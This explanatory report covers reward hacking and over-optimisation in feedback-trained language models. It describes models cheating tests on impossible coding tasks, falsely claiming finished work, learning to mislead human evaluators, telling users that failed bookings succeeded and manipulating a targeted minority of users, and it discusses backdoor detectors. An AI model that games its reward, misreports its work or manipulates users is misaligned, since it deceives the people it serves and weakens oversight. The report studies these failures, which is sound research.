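Litvak made his planted errors harder to find on purpose. Training has a similar effect without anyone intending it. When a flawed output passes, the policy becomes slightly more likely to produce others like it, and when the judge catches the flaw, the policy becomes slightly less likely to do so. The remaining flaws are increasingly ones the judge tends to miss. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects outputs for passing a judgement. Planted-error experiments apply none, because the researchers choose the errors and the judges' verdicts don't affect which errors come next.

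### Five rounds of selection

To see what selection does, suppose a policy produces 200 outputs, of which 100 are sound, 50 have flaw A and 50 have flaw B. Flaw A might be a column of figures with the wrong total, and flaw B a citation of a real paper that doesn't support the claim. The judge catches flaw A 60% of the time and flaw B only 5% of the time, and never faults sound work. It therefore detects 32.5% of the flawed outputs, close to the best results in the journal experiments.

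Each round multiplies the number of outputs of each type by that type's chance of passing. Sound work always passes, so it stays at 100. After one round, 50 × 0.4 = 20 outputs have flaw A and 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 have flaw B. After five rounds, 0.5 have flaw A and 38.7 have flaw B.

A second version adds a bonus for flaws that the judge misses, so they earn 1.2 times as much as sound work, as an exaggerated summary might. Flaw A shrinks to 48% of its previous level each round, while flaw B grows by 14%. The detection rate is the same in both versions because the bonus multiplies both flaws equally.

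| Round | Detection rate on remaining flaws | Flawed share, no bonus | Approval, no bonus | Flawed share, with bonus | Approval, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.5% | 50% | 84% | 50% | 84% |
| 1 | 21% | 40% | 91% | 45% | 90% |
| 2 | 13% | 35% | 95% | 43% | 94% |
| 3 | 9% | 32% | 97% | 44% | 96% |
| 4 | 7% | 30% | 98% | 47% | 97% |
| 5 | 6% | 28% | 98% | 49% | 97% |

Without the bonus, training reduces the flawed share from 50% to 28%, even though the judge misses two thirds of the flaws at the start. About four fifths of the reduction comes from flaw A, which almost disappears. Flaw B declines so slowly that it would take 30 rounds to bring the flawed share below 10%. The detection rate on the remaining flaws falls from 32.5% to about 6%, although the judge itself has not changed.

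With the bonus, the share of flawed outputs falls to 43% as flaw A disappears, then climbs back to 49%. By round 20 it would be 87%. A developer who watched only the judge's verdicts would see approval rise from 84% to 97%, close to the 98% in the version where training worked.

Much of the damage comes from the judge catching some flaws more often than others. A judge who caught each flaw 32.5% of the time would cut the flawed share to 12% in five rounds without the bonus and to 26% with it. With no penalty for failing, the reward condition allows a bonus of up to 48% for such a judge, but only about 5% for flaw B. So an average detection rate doesn't predict how training will go, and real judges do catch some errors more often than others. Reviewers in the BMJ trial spotted biased randomisation far more often than other errors, and all 12 of EduPanel's experts accepted the mistake about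 meiosis.

A "round" is an arbitrary unit. Five rounds raise each type's pass rate to the fifth power. The drift-penalised optimum for RLHF gives the same result if the reward is the logarithm of the pass rate and the penalty weight τ is 1/5. A weaker penalty corresponds to more rounds.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. In it, sound work becomes more common only because flawed work becomes rarer, but a real policy can also learn to do the task better. A policy that learns to check its sums might start checking its citations too. The judge could also improve if someone noticed flaw B and told the raters to look for it.

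It is too optimistic in others. If the judge had the 10% false-alarm rate of EduPanel's experts, it would fault sound work more often than it would catch flaw B, so flaw B would become more common relative to sound work even without a bonus. The calculation also starts with a fixed list of flaws, and a real policy can find others. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the starting model gives each of two reasonable answers 49% of the time and a third answer 2% of the time. The third answer is the worst, but it gets the highest reward because of a quirk in the reward model. The reward model looks fine on the starting model's outputs, because it prefers the better of the two common answers and the bad one rarely comes up.

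How far the policy then shifts depends on the strength of the drift penalty, τ. Suppose the bad answer's reward is 0.1 higher than the best answer's, and the starting model's odds of giving the bad answer rather than the best one are about 1 to 25. Training raises those odds to 1 to 9 if τ is 0.1, and to 6 to 1 if τ is 0.02. A researcher who tested the judge by planting only the starting model's common mistakes would have missed this one, because it was rare before training.

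### A perfect checker whose score falls

Measured detection also falls for a checker that makes no mistakes. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) studied tasks with two requirements. In GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, they counted an answer as a success only if it was correct and in a required format. One checker looked only at the format.

They scored the checker by how often it ranks a random success above a random failure, the same measure that gave 77% for EduPanel's experts. A perfect format checker always ranks a success above a badly formatted failure. It can't separate a success from a failure in the right format, which counts as half. If *q* is the share of failures that are in the right format, the checker's score is therefore

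$$1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

Before training, *q* was 0.16 and a perfect format checker scored 0.92. Training raised the share of answers in the right format from 42% to 98% and the share of full successes from 30% to 65%. Almost every remaining failure was a wrong answer in the right format, so *q* rose to 0.96 and the perfect checker's score fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. In another task that Cieślak and Łubiński tested, where the checker judged whether outputs were feasible, a perfect checker's score fell from 0.83 to 0.52.

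Here, badly formatted answers are flaw A, and wrong answers are flaw B, which the checker never catches. The low score fairly measures how well the checker now predicts success, but it doesn't show whether the checker has become worse at catching bad formatting.

A developer who misread the score might retrain the checker on the policy's latest outputs. Those contain almost no badly formatted answers, so the checker could lose its ability to detect them. In an experiment with ECG data, Cieślak and Łubiński found that retraining a checker on fresh outputs labelled only as successes or failures made it worse at its own task in every comparison. Keeping the old kinds of failure in the data prevented this. In the five-round example, only about one output in 270 has flaw A by the end, so a judge retrained only on those outputs would have few examples to learn from.

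### The over-optimisation curve

RLHF mostly optimises the policy against a reward model, which imitates the raters imperfectly and so adds errors of its own. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy is optimised further for high scores. Paying people to judge outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised policies against these smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy generates *n* answers and the one with the highest reward-model score is kept.

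The smaller models' scores kept rising. The true reward rose at first, peaked, and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy, these formulas describe the true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β have different values in the two formulas. Roughly, α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reverse it. Under best-of-*n*, the true reward peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its initial value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to its initial value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-*n* formula to data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results well up to 60,000.

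Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model learned almost nothing. Like stopping early, the drift penalty limited how far the policy went but didn't improve the true reward at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. The true reward peaked at almost the same distance for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. That is some evidence against the idea that more capable policies exploit a judge faster, but it rests on two small policies from 2022.

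The simulated rater made no mistakes, because it always preferred the answer it scored higher. The rise and fall therefore came only from the gap between the rater and the reward model's copy of the rater. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is not capturing a second gap, between what raters choose and what people want. The five-round example is about this second gap, and RLHF has both gaps.

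Gao and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the reward model's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high score would then partly select for noise. If the true reward and the noise had equal variance, half of any rise in the score would be a rise in true reward. But the true reward would still always rise with the score, so some other error must explain the fall in true reward. They suggest that the reward model had learned patterns that stop holding under further optimisation. For instance, longer answers may usually be better in the training data, but a policy that keeps lengthening its answers eventually makes them worse.

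*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI grader's score in similar terms, as true quality plus bias plus noise. Reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, occurs when optimisation increasingly exploits the bias. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that a reward model must predict existing labels well and stay reliable on the kinds of outputs that optimisation will favour.

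Later research has supported the curve and qualified it:

- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.
- *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model which overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. It also reports a 2025 analysis of best-of-*n* and similar methods, in which the true reward could rise throughout, peak, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. An imperfect judge doesn't guarantee Gao's curve.
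- Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data.

The result from Aouad and colleagues is that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, the data can't support any further gain, and more optimisation mostly exploits the reward model. The formula fitted well as they increased *M* from 600 to 300,000. It makes preference data look expensive, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √log *M* by only about 40%. The fit was slightly looser but still good after they made the labels noisy, which changed 33.6% of them. That agrees with the earlier evidence that random error does limited harm. But a 70-billion-parameter model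 supplied the labels, and Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or full policy training.

The curve also appears with AI graders and rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with a cheap model grading each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, that grader and a stronger one, which cost 20 times as much, both scored the model being trained on questions from other benchmarks. On medical questions the two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 it had fallen, while the training grader's score had climbed to 72%. On science questions the stronger grader's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

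The stronger grader is also a model and may misjudge the answers. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either grader would shift its curve up or down but couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that a bias that grows as the policy changes could. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter reference, which accepts a verdict only if three strong models from different developers agree. Those models matched human graders about as well as human graders match each other. *RubricArmor* (2026) sums up recent work as showing that policies learn to meet a rubric's literal criteria while their answers get worse overall.

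Yang and colleagues attribute the effect partly to generic criteria such as "well-organized", which recur across prompts. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary satisfies that criterion whatever the content. To counter this, they left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earned a reward every time. The policies reached about the same peak, but on science questions the decline was 16 to 18 points instead of 21.5. The same grader applies the remaining criteria, so it can still miss the same flaws.

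Developers can also collect new labels during training. If they retrain the reward model *k* times, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k*, assuming α and β stay the same each time. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports later findings that retraining slows over-optimisation, but that the gains shrink with each repetition. The new labels come from the same raters, so they correct the reward model's errors but not the raters' own.

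### Errors that reviewers are least likely to catch

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, applies this reasoning to research done by AI. It considers a leading proposal for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. Under this proposal, AI agents would do more and more of the research, and people would use the results to judge whether the next, more capable system is safe to deploy.

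Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding whether a model's results on an honesty test predict how it will behave outside the test. If developers train agents on people's approval of such work, the agents will learn to produce work that looks right to people. They will still make mistakes, but mostly ones that people don't notice.

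Human review of the finished work then adds little, because the reviewers miss the same kinds of flaws as the raters. In the five-round example, the judge misses 94% of the remaining flaws when checking the trained policy's outputs once more.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make different mistakes from people, which reviewers may not think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal) in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. A reviewer who reads only the agent's paper would miss the mistake, though it would take seconds to fix once someone noticed the file name.

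Unfamiliar mistakes and optimisation pressure are separate problems that make each other worse. A mistake new to reviewers may start with a low detection rate, like flaw B's, and optimisation then removes the familiar mistakes around it. But some unfamiliar machine mistakes are obvious, and training on people's judgements should remove those quickly.

Agents would also produce more research than people can review carefully, and copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes. Ten papers by ten agents may look like independent evidence even if they all rest on the same wrong assumption.

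The argument shows that errors become concentrated where reviewers are weakest, as happens in both versions of the five-round example, but not that errors become more common. In the version without the bonus, errors are harder to find but far fewer. AI research would end up less reliable than human research only if something favoured the hidden errors, such as reviewers preferring confident conclusions to hedged ones, or if agents started with more of them. Bowkis and colleagues say only that this "could be the case".

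Their evidence from current models is about a related problem. They report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. So models sometimes produce work that only looks successful. But people caught these cases fairly easily, and their argument is about cases people miss.

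A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a summary posted on LessWrong, thinks people will trust AI-generated work less because they will know it contains errors, even if they can't say where. Millions of AI papers might then persuade them about as much as thousands of human ones would, and the main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence. That seems right but incomplete, because readers also need to know roughly how much less to trust the work. In the five-round example, the judge approves 98% of outputs in one version and 97% in the other, while the share with flaws is 28% in one and 49% in the other. To know how much to trust the work, someone would have to measure the errors in a way that doesn't rely on the same reviewers.

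Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of the work, arguing in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that much alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science has made progress despite poor individual judgement, but attribute that progress to repeated testing that exposed the errors. Such testing may not be safe to rely on for a system that could do serious harm.

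### Authors optimise against reviewers too

The contrast with training may look exaggerated, because reviewers have always judged work that someone wrote to get past them. Authors choose topics that journals like, present results the way reviewers expect, and learn from each rejection. Worse practices include p-hacking, in which a researcher tries several analyses and reports one that came out statistically significant, and selective publication, in which researchers or journals publish only the positive results. Paper mills sell fabricated papers to people who need publications.

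Hullman puts this in economic terms in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026). A journal wants good science but can observe only signs of it, so authors have a reason to shift effort from the science to the signs. If reviewers reward preregistration (publishing an analysis plan in advance), authors will preregister more and may spend less time on things that are harder to check, such as a better theory. Hullman concludes that any AI reviewer can be gamed.

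P-hacking and selective publication produce flaws that reviewers can barely see. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, 100 of which are true. If their studies detect 80% of the true ones and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, they get 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones. If they publish only the positive results, 36% of the published claims are false. If they also try five independent analyses of each idea and report the best, the false share rises to about 67%. The real figure would be lower because analyses of the same data overlap.

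Each of those papers may be flawless as written, because the flaw lies in analyses and studies that the reviewer never sees. Its detection rate is therefore close to zero, as with flaw B. Reviewers may also rate these papers higher, since those in Emerson's experiment gave identical methods higher marks when the result was positive.

The objection is right about the mechanism, since a journal that accepts whatever passes review also selects for flaws that reviewers miss. The comparison then depends on how fast and how far that selection goes.

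The most obvious difference is speed. An author usually waits months for a verdict and may need years to get a paper through several journals. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours for R1's reinforcement learning, which would take about six days on 1,000 GPUs. A bad habit might take two generations of doctoral students to spread through a research field, while a policy can acquire one within a single training run.

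An author who submits four papers a year for 30 years gets about 120 verdicts, plus some for resubmissions. In one InstructGPT run, the reward model scored about 256,000 answers, roughly the number of verdicts that 2,100 such authors would get in their careers. Authors worldwide received an estimated 21.8 million reviews in 2020, far more than any one InstructGPT policy did, but nobody collects all those reviews and uses them to adjust a single author.

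AI is also making attempts easier for authors. Hullman cites research in which telling an AI analyst in capital letters to support the hypothesis led to aggressive p-hacking. Economists usually run 50 or so checks of whether a result survives changes to the analysis. Another paper she discusses argues that AI makes it so easy to try different analyses that they would now need about 7,000 checks to keep the rate of false findings the same. She also describes a possible spiral in which reviewers overwhelmed by submissions make noisier decisions, which encourages authors to submit more mass-produced work.

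Feedback is more frequent in training than in peer review, but each piece contains less information. A policy gets a score for every answer, while an author gets only a few reports, which explain what the reviewers objected to. A good report can help an honest author fix a flaw or a dishonest one hide it. A single score doesn't explain what was wrong with an answer, but Yang and colleagues' policies generated 16 answers to each prompt at every step, and the differences between the scores gradually show which kinds of answers the grader scores highly.

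Most authors also have reasons other than acceptance to get things right. They want to know the answer, they expect colleagues to build on the result, and retractions damage careers. Many would refuse to publish something they knew was false even if no one could find out. During reinforcement learning, the judge is a policy's only source of correction unless developers add another. The nearest equivalent to an author's other motives is the starting model, which learned from a great deal of honest writing, and the drift penalty that keeps the policy near it. This protection weakens as the policy moves away from the starting model, whereas an author's honesty doesn't necessarily wear down with each submission. Paper mills, which have almost no interest in whether a paper is true, are the exception among authors and the closest human parallel to a policy under optimisation.

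An author who discovers that reviewers never check a certain kind of claim may pass this on to a few co-authors and students, but when a policy learns the same thing about its judge, every copy of the model has it from then on. A paper mill can sell a template that reviewers accept to many customers, but even a large mill supplies only a small part of the literature.

Repeated flaws can also be easier to find and correct. Editors who recognise one paper from a paper mill can search for others built on the same template. A developer who finds a bad habit in a policy can try to remove it from all future copies at once, whereas journals have to persuade thousands of independent authors to stop p-hacking.

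Reviewers also learn from experience. After enough p-hacking scandals, they start asking for preregistration and distrusting p-values just under 0.05. A reward model stays the same until someone retrains it, so a trick that works once will keep working until then.

### Kind or degree

Authors and policies differ greatly, but only in degree. Both face a judge who misses some flaws more than others, and both end up with more of those flaws. The closest thing to a difference in kind is that training applies every verdict to one set of weights. Even there, paper mills and AI-assisted authors fall somewhere between ordinary authors and policies, and they are likely to move closer to policies as AI makes papers cheaper to produce.

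The sharper contrast is between planted errors and the other two kinds, the flaws in genuine manuscripts and in a trained policy's outputs. Godlee, Schroter and their colleagues chose errors regardless of what earlier reviewers had missed, so their detection rates of 25% to 33% correspond to round 0 in the table. Genuine manuscripts come from authors who have already adapted to reviewers, so reviewers may well detect a smaller share of their flaws. The outputs of a policy trained hard on the same judges could correspond to a much later round.

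How much further depends on the calculation's assumptions, mainly how unevenly the judge catches flaws and whether the flaws it misses raise an output's score. Measuring these requires experiments in which people judge a model's outputs before and after training.

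## Experiments on whether feedback training produces errors that raters miss

In the closest published experiment on this question, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on feedback and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, on tasks with a known right answer. The judges approved more of the wrong outputs after training. Other researchers have since found that the models lacked information they needed, so how far the result applies to ordinary RLHF is disputed.

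### Judging a model before and after training

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python program to solve a problem from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average. Both policies started from 7-billion-parameter models that are now obsolete.

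For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the policy separately against two reward models. The task-specific model learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages. The general model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two chatbots' answers.

The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts. True correctness correlated with evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49.

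Wen and colleagues hired 35 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and ten computer science or electronic engineering students for the programming task. They had started with 45 and 20 people respectively, but dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including some who seemed to be submitting text from ChatGPT. Evaluators had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. A correct judgement on a reading question earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50, so someone who was always right could make $60 an hour, about twice the usual rate for AI trainers. For programs, payment ranged from $1 for a confident wrong judgement to $9 for a confident correct one. Evaluators didn't know which model had written an output, and nobody judged the same question twice.

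| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 59.0% → 34.9% | 53.3% → 29.8% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues call the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved the false-positive rate, so the detection rate in the table is 100% minus this figure. They calculated the false-positive rate only for questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so its rise can't come from the policy failing on different questions.

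The detection rates for reading were close to those of journal reviewers, but this is a coincidence. An evaluator guessing at random between the two options would catch half of the wrong answers, while a journal reviewer who guessed would find almost no errors.

Coin-tossing would also give an error rate of 50%, so evaluators judging the policy trained on the task-specific reward did worse than chance. About half of the policy's answers were right, both before and after training. If exactly half are right, the error rate *e* is the average of the miss rate 1 − *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*, which gives

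$$d - f = 1 - 2e$$

With the general reward model, *d* − *f* fell from about 0.18 to 0.04. With the task-specific one, it fell from about 0.14 to −0.17, so evaluators faulted right answers more often than wrong ones. New pass-or-fail labels from these evaluators would have favoured wrong answers.

Careless judging doesn't seem to explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). A few gullible people didn't cause it either, because the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting. The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were ten evaluators and the p-value was 0.049. On reading questions, evaluators also approved more wrong answers with complete confidence after the model was trained.

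Wen and colleagues read the outputs and the evaluators' comments to see how training had changed the outputs. Arguments for wrong answers became more coherent and seemed better supported. Wrong programs became harder to follow, and more of them passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all three of the evaluator's tests but only 32.6% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, but evaluators noticed its mistake just by reading it.

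The reward and the evaluators relied on similar easy tests, so training mostly removed the errors that evaluators would have caught. As in the five-round example, the remaining errors were largely ones the judge didn't check for.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on the answer key and the full set of tests. Correctness improved, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than optimisation alone, caused most of the earlier increase. But the evaluators judged only 160 of the 250 questions in this comparison.

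Wen and colleagues also tested an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had used a similar detector on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when it saw a trigger, and it rated a flawed program as more suspect than a sound one 99.3% of the time. On Wen and colleagues' own model, even an improved version did little better than guessing. Success at finding flaws that researchers planted may therefore not carry over to flaws that training produced, whether the checker is a detector or a human reviewer.

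### What the models could see

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) describes an attempt to build on this work. They ran the published code for the reading task with the general reward model and got much the same training result, with reward rising and accuracy slipping. But the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions. The model had chosen B 88.5% of the time before reinforcement learning.

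Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. They had GPT-4o compare each cut story with the original. It classified 88.6% of the cut stories in the training set, and 86.4% in the validation set, as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. These classifications are probably fairly reliable, because GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

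These figures put a ceiling of about 57% on the policy's accuracy, which it would reach by answering correctly whenever the cut story was sufficient and guessing otherwise. It started at about 52%, so it had little room to improve.

Both the task-specific and the general reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

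Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 could not take inputs that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1, a newer and slightly larger model. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of answering first, and they changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it.

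Chandna and colleagues tested how much of this came from the full story by keeping the new model and instructions but cutting the stories again and hiding them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the policy needed the full story to improve its accuracy. But accuracy no longer fell as reward rose. Either the newer model or the new instructions had removed the fall, and they didn't test which.

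Chandna and colleagues describe their result as reward hacking disappearing, and they define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls. That definition may be too narrow here, because Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A policy whose accuracy stays near chance could still be learning to write more convincing arguments, and Chandna and colleagues could not check for this because they had no human evaluators. They also re-examined only one of the three settings, partly because each run needed eight high-end GPUs for about three days.

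The criticism by Chandna and colleagues applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs. The reward also depended partly on how the program behaved when it was run.

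Wen and colleagues replied that they had meant the supervision to be flawed. They argued that real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes either, and that earlier experiments on AI debate had also withheld the passage from judges. They said they had not prompted the policy to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They also said that cutting long inputs is common in reinforcement learning software, though they accepted that the largest companies could probably afford to avoid it.

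Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the debate experiments had help, such as a tool that marked which quotations came from the story. They also object that the paper never mentions these limits. An appendix table lists the task-specific reward model's inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw part of it. A reader could therefore hardly have worked out what was missing.

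The reply describes a plausible kind of bad supervision, but the paper claimed to study a standard RLHF pipeline. The reward model was also a poor imitation of the evaluators, who had the passage and could read about a fifth of it in three minutes at an ordinary speed, or search it for a quotation. The human results still show that people can become worse at judging a policy's outputs after the policy is trained. They don't show how often this happens when the policy and the reward model have the information they need.

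### Skill and information

The preferences behind the general reward model came from the same website in both studies. The policy learned almost nothing about answering correctly when the story was missing, but its accuracy rose by 23 points when the story was included. Better raters would not have fixed the setup without the story, because even a professor of literature who had never seen a story could judge only how well someone argued about it, not whether they were right.

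Unless wrong answers are harder to argue for, a judge who has only the argument to go on will find fault with right and wrong answers about equally often, so *d* and *f* will be nearly equal. The policy needs information too, because if it can't work out the answer, it can learn little except how to argue better.

This may be a reason to spend money on giving raters more information before spending it on hiring more expert raters. A generalist with the source document open may catch more errors than a specialist working from memory. Neither study tested this, because Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability and Chandna and colleagues had no evaluators.

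Peer review has a similar limit, since reviewers seldom see the code. ICLR accepted Wen and colleagues' paper, and its reviewers apparently did not notice the missing story. Chandna and colleagues discovered the omission because they ran the code. A more expert reviewer with only the manuscript would probably have missed it too.

### Feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in products. But they attribute those cases to feedback from users, which developers can collect from ordinary conversations, for example through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

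Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain why rater feedback differs from user feedback. A rater usually judges someone else's conversation, so the policy has no information about the rater and can only learn what works on raters in general. A user reveals a good deal about themselves in the conversation, so the policy can learn to treat different users differently. Some raters chat with the model they are judging, which makes them more like users.

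Users also have a stake in the answer. A user who wants to hear that their plan is good may reward a model for agreeing, and may not learn for months that the advice was bad. A paid rater reading the same conversation has less reason to want agreement.

Williams and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models. The scenarios included asking for emotional support, booking travel and discussing politics. After a few rounds of training, the model had learned to encourage harmful plans when a user wanted encouragement. In the booking scenario, users could not see that the booking tool had failed, and the model learned to tell them that the tool had worked.

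At first, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the emotional-support scenario with only 2% of users rewarding it. The policy learned to recognise those users from cues in the conversation and behaved harmfully only towards them, while the other 98% got appropriate answers. If a policy can tell users apart, a developer could therefore collect accurate feedback from nearly everyone and still train a model that harms the rest.

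Such a policy is also hard to detect. It scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of toxic language and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily). Those tests don't imitate the users whom the policy had learned to treat differently.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they mixed safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on some standard tests. In the other, an AI grader removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking scenario, the policy stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it instead tried to discourage users from booking at all, which the grader was less likely to flag.

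This training also made Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters more harmful. But no real people took part, and Williams and colleagues call one of the scenarios unrealistic. In it, users who followed harmful advice had a good experience and rated the model more highly. The study shows what a policy can learn if some users give this kind of feedback, but not how many real users do.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

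On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

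OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once and that this update added one built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unknown how much the new signal contributed.

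OpenAI's checks before the release had mostly looked good, but they included no specific test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over problems with behaviour, even if the measurements looked fine.

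The trial with users could not independently check the new reward signal, because both relied on what users liked in the moment. A model trained to please users was likely to do well in both. The expert testers, who were a different kind of judge, did notice something.

But OpenAI recognised the error within two days of finishing the release, partly from users' feedback. A fault that appears in many conversations becomes obvious to someone who reads a lot of them, even if each user is happy with their own. Williams and colleagues' 2% case would be much harder to spot this way.

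### Biases that remain in reward models

Developers have known for years that reward models favour long, confident and agreeable answers, and many have tried to correct this. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one at the top of a leading benchmark, and found that such biases persist. They also found that scores depend on the order of the answers and on how closely an answer's style resembles that of particular language models.

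One test for length bias used maths problems with three answers each: a short correct one, a wrong one of similar length and a correct one more than twice as long. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or long. An older reward model did much better when the correct answer was long. Several newer ones did worse when it was long, sometimes preferring the short wrong answer, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the preference for length.

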